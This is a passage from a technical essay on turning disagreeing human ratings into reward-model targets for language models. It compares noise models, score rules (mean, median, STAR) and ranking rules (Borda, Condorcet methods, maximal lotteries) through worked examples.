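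In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) make sharpness depend on a rater's traits, such as age, religion, employment and familiarity with language models. They fitted rewards and sharpness to 42,306 comparisons derived from the scores in PRISM, whose 1,500 raters came from 75 countries. Their main addition is a confidence interval for each reward. In one example, two film reviews had estimated rewards of 0.494 and 0.472, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −1.14 to 1.18, so the method treated them as tied. For two cocktail recipes, the interval ran from 0.38 to 2.71, entirely above zero, so the method ranked the first recipe higher.

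A developer can use these intervals to choose cautiously among several responses by picking the one whose reward has the highest lower limit. This guards against picking a response whose reward is high only because the estimate is poor. Liu and colleagues tested four versions of this rule with 20 to 128 candidate responses per prompt. A separate reward model scored the cautious choice higher in 17 of 20 comparisons, usually by 2% or less.

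The intervals cover sampling error within the model, but not the possibility that raters have different rewards. Liu and colleagues call sharpness "rationality" and estimate that raters aged 55 to 64 and people who have never married are more rational than the reference group. A simpler explanation is that some groups' tastes are closer to the model's estimated reward. If so, the model gives some raters more weight because their tastes match that estimate.

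### How dissent turns into error

Any model that assumes a single true reward can make this mistake. Suppose ten raters compare many pairs of equally good answers, one short and one long. Seven raters choose the short answer 90% of the time, and the other three choose the long answer 90% of the time. Short answers win 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of the comparisons. The plain Bradley–Terry model therefore estimates a reward gap of ln(0.66/0.34) = 0.66 in favour of short answers.

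If each rater has their own β, the best fit gives the seven who prefer short answers a β of 1, the three who prefer long answers a β of −1, and short answers a lead of ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. The model treats the three as if they had answered the question in reverse, so each long answer they choose counts as evidence for short ones. The result is the same as if all ten had preferred short answers. Under the training formula with λ = 1, a short answer that was initially as likely as a long one becomes 9 times as likely, instead of 1.9 times.

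Most raters in a minority agree with the majority about something. Suppose that half the pairs instead contrast an accurate answer with an inaccurate one, and that all ten raters choose the accurate answer 90% of the time. The three minority raters now agree with the majority on half the pairs and oppose it on the other half, so their best-fitting β is 0, the same as for a rater who chooses at random. The model then gives no weight to their preference for long answers or to their judgments of accuracy, which are as reliable as the majority's.

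### Asking the same rater again

Repeated questions can distinguish these three raters from coin-tossers. Someone who makes a given choice 90% of the time gives the same answer twice 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). In the example with both kinds of pair, different raters would look like this:

| Rater | Agrees with the estimated rewards | Repeats their own choice |
|---|---|---|
| Member of the majority | 90% | 82% |
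| Prefers accurate but long answers | 50% | 82% |
| Answers at random | 50% | 50% |
| Has the question backwards | 10% | 82% |

Twenty repeated pairs per rater are enough to separate most consistent raters from random ones. If a developer classifies anyone who repeats at least 14 choices as consistent, about 6% of random raters will pass and about 5% of consistent ones will fail. The developer should randomly swap the two responses' positions when repeating a pair, because otherwise a spammer who always clicks on the left will look perfectly consistent.

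A few questions with agreed answers can identify a rater who misread the instructions and is choosing the worse answer, which repeated questions can't do because that rater is consistent. Someone who likes long answers will still reject a plain factual error, while someone who has misread the instructions will choose it. A rater who understands "helpful" differently from everyone else may pass both tests, so the developer has to ask what they took the word to mean.

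Existing datasets rarely allow these corrections. Ghafouri and colleagues note that in widely used RLHF data, the same person seldom rates the same output twice. More raters per item would help show whether a disagreement follows a pattern, but many datasets have few. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines hate-speech labels with three raters per post, and acknowledges that this is too few to tell whether a two-to-one split reflects a different threshold for offence or one person misreading the post.

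In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters' demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in how much they contradicted themselves. PluriHarms contains harm scores rather than the preferences between responses that Liu and colleagues used from PRISM. But if traits barely predict self-contradiction, the age and marriage effects in PRISM more likely reflect taste than carelessness.

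### Comparing one noise model with another

A Bayesian would reply that these failures come from a bad noise model and that the remedy is a better one. By Bayes' rule,

P(rewards | answers) ∝ P(answers | rewards) × P(rewards)

The first factor on the right is the noise model, which gives the probability of each answer given the rewards. Every aggregation rule meant to recover a true reward relies on such a model, even if only implicitly. Making the model explicit lets a developer compare it with alternatives. One alternative to the single-reward model divides raters into groups, each with its own rewards, and estimates which group each rater belongs to. Ivey's NUTMEG similarly keeps systematic differences between groups of raters.

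Suppose one of the three raters who like accurate, long answers judges 20 pairs of each kind, choosing the accurate answer 18 times and the long answer 18 times. With β = 0, the probability of their exact sequence of answers is 0.5⁴⁰. If they belong to a group that chooses accurate answers 90% of the time and long answers 90% of the time, the probability is 0.9³⁶ × 0.1⁴, about 2.5 million times higher. A fair comparison has to allow for the second model's greater flexibility, for instance by testing both models on answers that were not used to fit either one, but with a difference this large, the result is unlikely to change.

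But in the example where all the pairs differ only in length, the comparison can't distinguish the two models. One shared reward with β = −1 for three raters predicts exactly the same answers as two groups with opposite rewards, so no amount of such data can favour either model. The developer must still choose between them, because the first model implies reversing the minority's answers and the second implies respecting them. That choice depends on the prior, meaning what the developer believed before seeing the answers. It is much more plausible that three people in ten like longer answers than that three in ten misread a simple question.

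Ghafouri and colleagues accept that richer noise models could accommodate much of what they found, but they object that a developer can't tell from a good fit what to do about it. The developer should leave out an answer that reflects no preference, rewrite a confusing question, and count a real minority preference. A model with separate groups makes it possible to count the minority preference, but it gives the developer several sets of rewards for the same responses, and the developer still has to choose a rule for combining them.

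## Aggregating scores: mean, median and score with a runoff

After correcting the scores as far as seems justified, a developer still has a table in which people disagree. Four score-based rules cover most of the practical ways to turn it into a reward target:

- The mean adds up a response's scores and divides by the number of raters. In elections, this is score voting or range voting.
- The trimmed mean drops the same number of scores from the top and bottom of each response's list, then averages the rest.
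- The median puts a response's scores in order and takes the middle one.
- STAR, short for "score then automatic runoff", finds the two responses with the highest means. It then picks whichever of the two more raters scored above the other.

In the five-rater example, two of the rules choose B and two choose A:

| Rule | A | B | C | Winner | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.6 | 7.2 | 3.2 | B | 0 |
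| Trimmed mean, one score off each end | 5 | 7 | 3 | B | 0 |
| Median | 7 | 6 | 2 | A | 2.6 |
| STAR | 3 votes in runoff | 2 votes in runoff | misses runoff | A | 2.6 |

The regrets are calculated by treating the scores as true utilities. The trimmed mean lies between the mean and the median. With five raters, dropping the two highest and two lowest scores leaves only the median, which changes the winner from B to A.

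### Why the mean has no regret, and when

If every score equals the rater's utility, then the mean score of response y is its average utility, u(y). The response with the highest mean score therefore has the highest average utility, so its regret is 0.

The case for the mean assumes that a point is worth the same to every rater. Honest raters can still violate this by using scales with different units. Their scales don't need a common zero, though. Suppose that rater i gives y the score a·uᵢ(y) + bᵢ, where a is the same positive number for everyone and bᵢ is that rater's generosity. The mean score is then a·u(y) plus the average of the bᵢ, where u(y) is the average of the uᵢ(y). If every rater scores every response, the average of the bᵢ is the same for every response and can't change the order. If different people score different responses, a weak response can win because its raters were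 generous.

*Characterizations of scoring methods for preference aggregation* lists a theorem by the economists d'Aspremont and Gevers that gives conditions under which a rule has to rank responses by their total utility, which produces the same order as the mean. The conditions are that the rule treats all raters alike, respects unanimous preferences, and compares two responses using only their own scores. Its order must also stay the same when individual raters' zero points shift or all raters' units change by the same factor.

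The guarantee also weakens gradually as the mean scores become less accurate. If every response's mean score is within ε of its average utility, choosing the response with the highest mean gives a regret of at most 2ε, because the best response can be underrated by at most ε and the chosen one overrated by at most ε. In the five-rater example, B leads by 2.6 points, so A can be better only if at least one mean is off by 1.3 or more.

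### What the median protects against

The median does not depend on how far a score lies above or below it. Raters 4 and 5 gave B a 9, but B's median would still be 6 if they had given it a 10. In *A theory of measuring, electing, and ranking*, Balinski and Laraki (2007) based a voting method called majority judgment on the median. They credit the central argument to the statistician Francis Galton, who observed in 1907 that a majority would reject any value other than the middle one as too high or too low.

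They also count how many raters could raise a final grade by changing their own, and add the number who could lower it. With n raters, the worst-case total is 2n for the mean and n + 1 for the median, or 10 and 6 with five raters.

But the few raters who can move the median may move it a long way. A's scores in order are 1, 1, 7, 7, 7. If one of the three raters who gave it a 7 changes that to a 1, A's median falls from 7 to 1, while its mean falls by only 1.2. The median is stable when most scores lie close together, but when raters form two camps of nearly equal size, one person can move it from one camp's score to the other's.

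The earlier example with 51 raters, five of whom may give 0 to the better response and 10 to the worse, shows how much protection each rule gives against misread scales. If both responses have true values near the middle of the scale, the rules pick the better one about this often:

| Rule | All 51 read the scale correctly | Five use it upside down |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 90% | 8% |
| Trimmed mean, five scores off each end | 89% | 23% |
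| Median | 84% | 47% |
| Majority vote | 84% | 59% |

Trimming does almost no harm when every rater reads the scale correctly. When five raters misread it, trimming removes their zeros from the better response's scores, but also that response's five highest genuine scores. The median has a milder version of the same problem. The five misread scores lower the better response's median by about 0.27 and raise the other's by about as much, just enough to cancel the true difference of 0.5 points.

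### Objections to the median

The median can also discard information that nearly everyone would want it to use. Laslier (2018), in *The strange "Majority Judgment"*, gives an example with 101 voters who score two candidates out of 20:

| Number of voters | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 11 |
| 50 | 9 | 0 |
| 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Median | 9 | 10 |
| Mean | 14.4 | 5.5 |

The median picks B, although 100 of the 101 voters prefer A by at least nine points. If we sort both sets of scores and compare them place by place, A is nine points ahead everywhere except in the middle, where it is one point behind, and the median depends only on the middle score.

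With the median, adding raters who prefer A can also make B win. In another of Laslier's examples, nine friends grade two restaurants, and the median grades are "quite good" for A and "acceptable" for B. Two more friends then rate A "excellent" and B "very good". B's median rises to "good", A's stays the same, and the group switches to B. This can't happen with the mean, because anyone who scores A above B adds more to A's total. Laraki (2022), in *Electoral reform*, replies that this problem is rare, and that every Condorcet-consistent method can also leave a voter better off not voting.

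Ties are a more common problem. Balinski and Laraki describe a 2006 trial at a wine competition where juries of up to five people used five grades, and 97% of the grades given were one of just three. A five-point scale for language-model responses could easily produce many equal medians. Majority judgment breaks a tie by removing one median grade from each candidate and comparing the medians of the remaining grades, using the lower of the two middle grades when an even number remain. For example, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5 and 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 both have a median of 4. Removing one 4 from each leaves lower middle grades of 3 and 4, so the second response, whose raters disagreed less, wins.

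### A runoff between the two highest means

In STAR, the two candidates with the highest scores become finalists, and the one that more voters scored above the other wins. Wolk, Quinn and Ogren (2023), in *STAR Voting, equality of voice, and voter satisfaction*, describe the original version, in which voters give scores from 0 to 5 and the runoff ignores voters who scored both finalists equally. They want the winner to have broad support in the scores and also a majority over the closest rival. Wolk directs an organisation that campaigns for voting reforms, including STAR.

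In the five-rater example, B and A reach the runoff with means of 7.2 and 4.6, and A wins by three votes to two. If scores are true utilities, STAR's regret is either zero or the gap between the two highest means. The majority has only limited influence, since a response that ranks third by mean score can't win.

That limit is also why STAR is not fully Condorcet-consistent. A Condorcet winner that reaches the runoff will win it, but it may not get there. Smith (2018), in *STAR voting*, gives a case with 43 voters:

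| Number of voters | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 12 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| 12 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 95 | 90 | 85 |

C beats A by 24 votes to 19 and B by 25 to 18, so C is the Condorcet winner. But 25 of the voters who prefer C to one of its rivals give it only a 1, and it finishes third and misses the runoff, in which A beats B by 25 to 18. Smith, who favours plain score voting, thinks A is arguably the right winner, and the score totals support that view if they measure utility.

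Near-duplicates can cause the same failure, and a language model often produces them when it answers the same prompt several times. Suppose the five raters also see B′, a slightly worse copy of B, and score it 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8. B′ has a mean of 6.8, so the runoff is now between B and B′, and B wins. A still beats every other response by three votes to two, but it misses the runoff because of B′, which no rater ranked first.

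### Strength of feeling and added responses

Technically Exists' *Why I like STAR voting* includes a well-known example in favour of scores, in which three friends choose one pizza topping. Two of them love mushrooms but like pepperoni slightly more. The third is a vegetarian who also loves mushrooms. If the first two give pepperoni 10 and mushrooms 9, and the vegetarian gives pepperoni 0 and mushrooms 10, the means are 6.7 for pepperoni and 9.3 for mushrooms. A majority vote and STAR both choose pepperoni. Most people would presumably order mushrooms, because the two friends lose very little and the third can eat.

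Laraki's argument for grades doesn't depend on measuring how far apart the grades are. Suppose that 40% of raters call response A excellent, 36% acceptable and 24% inadequate, while the figures for B are 36%, 34% and 30%. A gets more excellent grades and fewer inadequate ones. Even so, 60% of raters may prefer B, if 36% call A acceptable and B excellent, and 24% call A inadequate and B acceptable. A majority vote would then choose B, the response with the worse set of grades. A has the higher mean whatever numbers a developer assigns to the three grades, as long as better grades get higher numbers.

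The other main argument is that adding or removing B′ can't change whether A ranks above B by mean score, provided that raters keep their scores fixed. Each response's mean depends only on its own scores. The same is true of the median and the trimmed mean, but not of STAR, as the duplicate of B showed.

Rules that use only rankings can't offer this guarantee without giving up something else. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no such rule can always do all three of these things: follow unanimous preferences, avoid giving one person all the power, and order any two options using only people's preferences between those two. The theorem doesn't cover rules that also use strength of preference, as *A voting theory primer for rationalists* explains. Blackorby and Bossert (2004) argue in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* that the most promising way to avoid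 Arrow's result is to use more information of this kind, including comparisons between people.

### Whether one rater's points match another's

Scores avoid Arrow's impossibility only if they are comparable across raters. Balinski and Laraki prove that if each rater may stretch or compress the scale in their own way, so that only the order of their grades carries meaning, the impossibility also applies to grading rules. The obvious objection to assuming comparability is that nobody can check whether one rater's 7 reflects the same satisfaction as another's.

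In majority judgment, raters choose from words such as "excellent" and "poor". These words must mean the same to everyone, but the steps between them don't have to be equal. Balinski and Laraki give the example of a 100-point scale on which the step from 98 to 99 could be worth five times the step from 75 to 76. In the five-rater table, suppose that raters use 7 or more for answers they would send unchanged, so that scores of 1, 6, 7 and 9 are really worth 0, 2, 9 and 10. A's mean becomes 5.4 and B's 5.2, which reverses their order, but A still has the higher median.

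The median is more sensitive than the mean to differences in raters' generosity, though. Suppose rater 1 scores everything two points lower, giving A 5, B 4 and C 0. All three means fall by 0.4, so their order stays the same. But A's median falls from 7 to 5 while B's stays at 6, so B wins, even though rater 1 still prefers A by one point. A developer who worries about unequal steps has a reason to use the median, but should first correct for harsh and generous raters.

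Laslier doubts that all voters mean the same thing by the same words, and thinks the assumption that they do can't be verified. Laraki replies that other ballots have the same problem, since one voter's first choice may be excellent and another's merely the least bad. Laraki adds that two grades of "excellent" have more in common than two first places. This is a fair defence of asking for grades, but it doesn't show that the grades are comparable enough to override a majority. A developer who finds the comparison too doubtful can count votes instead, but that also weighs people's preferences against each other, because it treats a one-point preference the same as an eight-point preference.

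Raters may also rescale their own scores to fit the options in front of them, which has the same effect as range normalisation. If the two friends who slightly prefer pepperoni use the whole scale, they give it 10 and mushrooms 0. The means are then 6.7 for pepperoni and 3.3 for mushrooms, so the mean agrees with the majority. Technically Exists uses this point to defend STAR, because plain score voting would also choose pepperoni if people rescaled. Rescaling need not be an attempt to manipulate the result. In the simulations by Wolk and colleagues, an honest STAR voter fits their utilities to the 0–5 scale.

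It also undermines the guarantee about added responses. If someone adds a topping that all three friends hate, the first two can give it the 0 and return mushrooms to 9, which puts mushrooms back in front. Supporters of majority judgment reply that fixed verbal grades describe a candidate's merit rather than its place in the current list. A developer can test whether raters use grades that way by having two random groups score the same pair of responses, with a very bad third response added for one group. If the two groups score the original pair differently, the scale needs firmer anchors, such as example responses with agreed scores.

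### Turning the result into a regression target

The mean is easy to use for training. The developer attaches a mean score to each response and trains the reward model to predict it, with the squared error as the penalty. Averaging beforehand isn't even necessary. If a response has n scores sᵢ with mean m, then for any prediction r

Σ(r − sᵢ)² = n(r − m)² + Σ(sᵢ − m)²

The last term doesn't depend on r, so the best prediction is m either way. The only difference is that training on individual scores gives more weight to responses with more raters.

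To aggregate by median, the developer can use each response's median as the target or train on individual scores with the absolute error, Σ|r − sᵢ|. The second option works because, as Balinski and Laraki prove, the middle grade minimises the total distance to all the grades. For response A, a prediction of 7 has a total absolute error of 12, against 14.4 for a prediction of 4.6. With squared errors the totals are 72 and 43.2, so 4.6 is better. The choice of training error is therefore also a choice of aggregation rule, and a reward model that fits the five-rater scores as closely as possible will put B first under squared error and A first under absolute error.

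A trimmed mean can serve as each response's target, just as the mean can. STAR is harder to use because it produces a winner rather than a number. Using the mean scores as targets would put B back above A. The developer can instead record that A beat B and train on comparisons, but the result may depend on which other responses were in the batch. With A, B and C, the label is "A over B". With B′ added, B wins and the label becomes "B over A". The reward model scores each response without seeing the rest of the batch, so it cannot fit both labels.

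Keeping only the mean makes training simple but discards most of the information in the ratings. Response A's mean of 4.6 came from scores of 7, 7, 7, 1 and 1, which have a standard deviation of 2.9. A response with scores of 5, 5, 5, 4 and 4 has the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5. Everyone found that response mediocre, while three people liked A and two disliked it. The mean also omits how many raters there were and whether the same people gave the low scores on every prompt.

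A developer can keep more information by training the model to predict how many raters would give each score. The developer can later use these predictions to calculate a mean, a trimmed mean or a median, but not a majority margin. In Laraki's example, the same two sets of grades could occur whether 60% of raters prefer B or none do. To tell these cases apart, the developer has to record which scores for the two responses came from the same rater.

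## Aggregating rankings and comparisons: Borda, Condorcet methods and lotteries

Ranking-based methods use counts of how many raters prefer each response to each of the others. A developer who knows which scores came from the same rater can compute these counts from the scores. Direct comparisons also provide them.

### The matrix of majority margins

In the five-rater example, raters 1 to 3 rank the responses A, B, C, and raters 4 and 5 rank them B, C, A. A therefore has a majority margin of 3/5 − 2/5 = 0.2 over both B and C, and B, which all five raters prefer to C, has a margin of 1 over C. Doing this for every pair gives a matrix in which each row holds one response's margins over the others:

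| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | −0.2 | 0 | 1.0 |
| C | −0.2 | −1.0 | 0 |

The Borda, Copeland, minimax, ranked-pairs and maximal-lottery rules all need only this matrix, so a developer can store it once and compare their results.

The Borda rule gives a response one point each time a rater prefers it to another response, so with three responses a first place is worth 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0. A gets 3 × 2 = 6 points, B gets 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7, and C gets 2 × 1 = 2, so B wins. Dividing by the ten comparisons each response takes part in (five raters, two opponents) gives Borda scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2. Summing each row of the matrix gives the same order, with 0.4 for A, 0.8 for B and −1.2 for C.

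Copeland's method counts how many other responses each response beats by a majority. A has two wins, B has one and C has none, so A comes first. The two rules disagree because Borda adds up the sizes of the margins, while Copeland's method uses only their signs. B's unanimous win over C counts five times as much as A's narrow win over B under Borda, but the same under Copeland's method.

### Three majority methods and a cycle

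Copeland's method, minimax and ranked pairs are all Condorcet-consistent, so all three choose A here. They can differ when no response beats all the others. The 23 rankings that Conitzer and colleagues use to set voting methods against each other are an example. Call the three alternatives X, Y and Z, to keep them apart from the five-rater table:

| Number of raters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
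| 4 | X | Y | Z |
| 4 | X | Z | Y |
| 9 | Y | Z | X |
| 4 | Z | X | Y |
| 2 | Z | Y | X |

X beats Y by 12 votes to 11, Y beats Z by 13 to 10, and Z beats X by 15 to 8. Each rater's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle.

**Copeland's method**

1. For each pair, find the response that more raters prefer.
2. Count each response's wins.
3. Choose the response with the most wins.

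In the cycle, each response has one win, so the result is a three-way tie and the developer needs another rule to break it.

**Minimax**

1. For each response, find its largest defeat.
2. Choose the response whose largest defeat is smallest.

X loses to Z by 7 votes, Y loses to X by 1, and Z loses to Y by 3. Minimax chooses Y.

**Ranked pairs**

1. List the majority wins from the largest margin to the smallest.
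2. Go down the list and accept each win, unless it would complete a cycle with the wins already accepted.
3. Read off the order.

Z over X comes first and Y over Z comes second. Together they put Y above X, so the method skips X's one-vote win over Y. The final order is Y, Z, X.

Maskin (2024) points out in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* that, with three responses, minimax and ranked pairs both resolve a cycle by setting aside the narrowest majority. Y, Z, X is also the most likely true order under Condorcet's assumption about errors, because it agrees with 39 of the 69 pairwise judgments and no other order agrees with more than 37. Under Borda, Z wins instead, with 25 points to 24 for Y and 20 for X.

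A cycle in a small sample may be due to chance. If people were evenly split on a pair, the margin among 23 raters would still typically be about 5 votes either way (√23 = 4.8). All three margins here are less than twice that size. A developer who finds such a cycle could sensibly ask more raters about the pair with the narrowest margin before relying on a rule to break the cycle.

*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) reviews evidence on how often cycles prevent a Condorcet winner. A summary of 37 empirical studies concluded that the problem probably isn't widespread. In simulations with 15 voters whose preferences depended on their positions in a political space, a Condorcet winner existed 98% of the time with three candidates, but only 59% of the time with 50. That many candidates is rare in an election but easy to reach when a developer samples responses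 to one prompt.

### Choosing at random: maximal lotteries

A rule can assign each response a probability instead of breaking a cycle. A *maximal lottery* is a set of probabilities that no response or other lottery beats on average. It is an optimal strategy in a game where two players each secretly pick a response. The first player's score is the majority margin of their response over the other player's, and the second player loses whatever the first gains. In the cycle above, a player who always picks Y will lose to an opponent who picks X, so players do better to randomize their choice.

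To solve the game, let x, y and z be the probabilities of picking X, Y and Z. Measure the margins in votes. The mixture must not lose on average to any fixed choice, and in this cycle it breaks exactly even against all three:

against X: 7z − y = 0

against Y: x − 3z = 0

against Z: 3y − 7x = 0

The first line gives y = 7z and the second gives x = 3z. Since the probabilities add up to 1, z = 1/11. The maximal lottery therefore chooses X with probability 3/11 (27%), Y with probability 7/11 (64%) and Z with probability 1/11 (9%). Z, the Borda winner, gets the smallest probability.

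John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that a solution exists, and linear programming finds one quickly even with many responses. The solution is unique if the number of raters is odd and every rater ranks all the responses without ties. A Condorcet winner always gets probability 1, as A does in the five-rater example.

| Rule | Five-rater example | 23-rater cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | B | Z |
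| Copeland | A | Three-way tie |
| Minimax | A | Y |
| Ranked pairs | A | Y |
| Maximal lottery | A, 100% | X 27%, Y 64%, Z 9% |

The probabilities can jump when a narrow majority reverses. If one of the raters who ranked X, Y, Z swaps X and Y, then Y beats X by 12 to 11 and becomes the Condorcet winner, and its probability rises from 64% to 100%. Minimax and ranked pairs choose Y before and after the swap.

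A random winner doesn't fit the usual idea of a reward target, because the lottery is neither a reward for each response nor an ordering of them. But a language model already chooses its responses at random, so a developer can treat the lottery as the probabilities that the trained model should have. It's possible to work backwards to rewards that would produce them. Under the training formula with its penalty for drifting from the starting model, the required reward is, up to a constant,

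r(y) = λ · ln(p(y) / π₀(y))

where p(y) is the lottery's probability for response y and π₀(y) is its starting probability. If λ = 1 and all three responses start out equally likely, Y's reward has to be ln 7 = 1.95 higher than Z's. If the model initially wrote Z nine times as often as Y, the gap would have to be 4.14. These rewards only say how far to move the model from where it started, and they don't measure how good a response is. A response with probability 0 would need a reward of minus infinity.

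*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) recommends training language models towards maximal lotteries. It proves that Nash learning, a family of methods that trains a model directly on pairwise preferences, approximates these lotteries.

Whether a random answer is acceptable depends on the prompt. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig think lotteries would be highly controversial for electing a president but suit small decisions that a group makes often, such as where to have lunch. A chatbot's everyday answers are more like these small decisions. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that always giving the same answer to a controversial question may even be unfair, because any single answer leaves out something relevant. Lotteries are less suitable for safety decisions. If X is a full answer, Y an answer with a warning and Z a refusal, a user who gets Z can ask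 again and may get X.

Maximal lotteries also don't choose responses in proportion to their support. In the five-rater example, raters 4 and 5 get their last choice every time. Random dictatorship, which picks a rater at random and uses that person's favourite, would choose A 60% of the time and B 40%. But it would give some probability to any response that even one rater ranked first, however much everyone else disliked it.

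### Arrow's theorem and what each rule gives up

Arrow's theorem shows that, with three or more responses, no rule for combining individual rankings into one collective ranking can meet four conditions at once. The rule must work for every possible set of rankings (*unrestricted domain*) and follow unanimous preferences (the *Pareto principle*). It must order any two responses using only raters' preferences between those two (*independence of irrelevant alternatives*), and no single rater's preferences may always determine the collective ranking (*non-dictatorship*).

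Taking a majority vote on each pair meets every condition except unrestricted domain, because the majorities can form a cycle, which isn't a ranking. Borda always produces a ranking (possibly with ties) but violates independence. Suppose raters 4 and 5 move C from between B and A to the bottom. A then gets 8 points and B gets 7, so A wins, although no rater has changed their order of A and B.

Copeland's method and ranked pairs also violate independence, but only when there are cycles. Without cycles, they rank any two responses in the order a majority prefers. In the 23 rankings, ranked pairs puts Y above X, although 12 raters prefer X. If every rater moved Z to the bottom, ranked pairs would put X above Y.

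Minimax also violates independence, and ranking all the responses by their largest defeats would violate the Pareto principle too. If every rater prefers P to Q and Q to R, Q and R both suffer a unanimous defeat, so they tie for last place. Minimax can choose a winner, but the sizes of the defeats would make poor rewards for the other responses.

Maximal lotteries assign probabilities to responses instead of producing a collective ranking. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a proof that maximal lotteries are the only random rule to satisfy a version of Arrow's conditions adapted to lotteries. Adding a response can still change the probabilities of the others. In the 23 rankings, X has a probability of 27%, but it would have 100% without Z.

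### Near-copies of a response

The failure of independence matters especially for language models, because they produce so many near-duplicates. Suppose that the five raters also see A′, a slightly worse copy of A, and that each of them ranks it directly below A. With four responses, a first place is worth 3 points:

| | Borda points without A′ | Borda points with A′ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 11 |
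| A′ | | 6 |
| B | 7 | 9 |
| C | 2 | 4 |

The copy makes A the winner. All five raters prefer A to A′, so A gains five points, while B gains only two, from the raters who prefer B to A. If the extra response were a slightly worse copy of B instead, B would win by 12 points to 9. So the Borda winner can depend on which answer the language model wrote twice.

A Condorcet winner still wins if we add a copy of some response and everyone ranks the copy just below the original. In a cycle, though, such a copy can change the result of Copeland's method. If we add a copy Y′ just below Y in the 23 rankings, X and Y each have two wins and Z still has one, so Z drops out of the tie.

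Minimax is vulnerable to copies of an answer if raters disagree about how to rank them. Suppose that nine raters see three versions of one answer and a single different answer, W. Five raters prefer all three versions to W, and four prefer W to all three. The versions beat each other in a cycle, by six votes to three each time. Each version's largest defeat is by three votes and W's is by one, so minimax chooses W. If only one version were listed, W would lose. Darlington (2018) argues for minimax in *Are Condorcet and Minimax Voting Systems the Best?*, but recommends limiting it to the *Smith set*, the smallest group of candidates who all beat everyone outside the group. The Smith set here is the three versions, so W can no longer win. Ranked pairs also places all three versions above W.

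Maximal lotteries guarantee that adding or removing a copy of a response doesn't change the probability of any other response, provided every rater ranks the copies next to each other. Halpern and colleagues warn that this guarantee doesn't extend to near-copies, however close. For example, suppose 51% of raters prefer response P to response Q, but Q′, a slightly improved Q, beats P by 51% to 49% and also beats Q. Adding Q′ reduces P's probability from 1 to 0. Any Condorcet-consistent rule would also switch to Q′, because a tiny improvement can change which side has the majority.

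### Broad acceptability or majority support

Both sides of the old dispute between Borda and Condorcet use examples like the five-rater table. In Maura-Rivero and colleagues' version, three people rank colours blue, red, green and two rank them red, green, blue, so blue corresponds to A and red to B. Borda chooses red by 7 points to 6. Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider this a mistake because most people put blue first, and they argue that a language model should return what the majority wants. If the model returned B in the five-rater example, three of the five raters would vote to replace it with A.

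Maskin uses the same pattern with groups of 55% and 45% and defends Borda's choice. His argument also applies to the five-rater example. Raters 1 to 3 put A directly above B, while raters 4 and 5 put B above A with C in between, which suggests that raters 4 and 5 see a bigger difference. Suppose we know nothing about the responses and treat each rater's three utilities as independent random numbers between 0 and 10. The highest, middle and lowest then average 7.5, 5 and 2.5, so the expected gap is 2.5 points between neighbours and 5 between first and last. The three raters who prefer A therefore lose 3 × 2.5 = 7.5 points in total if B wins, while the two who prefer B lose 2 × 5 = 10 if A wins, so B is the better choice on average.

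Maskin's argument requires only that the three responses are interchangeable to an outside observer before the rankings come in. Utilities don't have to be independent or lie between 0 and 10. But the argument is about averages, and particular raters can differ from them. Borda chooses B, which is right for the original scores but wrong for the second set, which fits the same rankings.

The assumption about interchangeable responses is the weak point in language-model training. If C is a near-copy of A, its position between B and A is almost no evidence of how much raters 4 and 5 dislike A. The same is true if the batch contains poor responses that some raters happen to put between B and A. With nine responses, the most that the InstructGPT contractors ranked at once, B can win under Borda even if 88% of raters put A first and B second, provided that the other 12% put B first and A last.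 B then averages 7.12 points per rater and A averages 7.04. A defender of Borda would say that those 12% showed how bad they think A is by ranking it below the seven other responses. A critic would say that the developer chose to include those seven responses, and that A would have beaten B 88 to 12 without them.

Another argument for Borda doesn't depend on strength of preference. Suppose six raters join the original five, two with each of the rankings A, C, B; C, B, A; and B, A, C. Among these six, every response has two first places, two second places and two last places, so they seem to cancel out. Borda treats them that way, giving each response another 6 points, and B still leads A by one. But A is no longer the Condorcet winner, because B now beats A by six votes to five and C by seven to four. A majority method can therefore change its choice when a group that is neutral as a whole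 is added. Condorcet's defenders can answer that the group isn't neutral between A and B, since four of its six members prefer B.

Brandl, Brandt and Seedig generalize this to the condition that if two groups of voters choose the same result separately, they should also choose it together. Borda satisfies the condition, but an earlier theorem they cite shows that no Condorcet-consistent rule without randomness can. Maximal lotteries satisfy it and also choose the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, so Brandl and colleagues present them as one possible resolution of the dispute. They prove that maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies both this condition and a strong form of the guarantee about copies. Their proof treated voters as fractions of a population. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) extends it to any finite number of voters.

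Maskin proved that Borda is the only rule that satisfies a weakened version of Arrow's independence condition along with some conditions that most standard voting rules meet. The weakened version allows the order of two responses to depend on how each rater orders them and on how many other responses that rater places between them. *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends the result from a continuum of voters to a finite number. *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2020) weakens independence in a different way, combines it with five common conditions, and arrives at a different method. These theorems show what someone must accept to support a rule, but not that everyone should accept it.

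Borda also tends to reward responses that nobody ranks low. In the five-rater example, B is first or second for everyone, while A is last for two people. This tendency suits an assistant that serves a broad public, though Halpern and colleagues mention the classic complaint that Borda favours bland responses over distinctive ones. Darlington argues for majority methods partly from simulations and partly because Borda gives raters a strategic reason to put a strong rival to their favourite at the bottom of their rankings.

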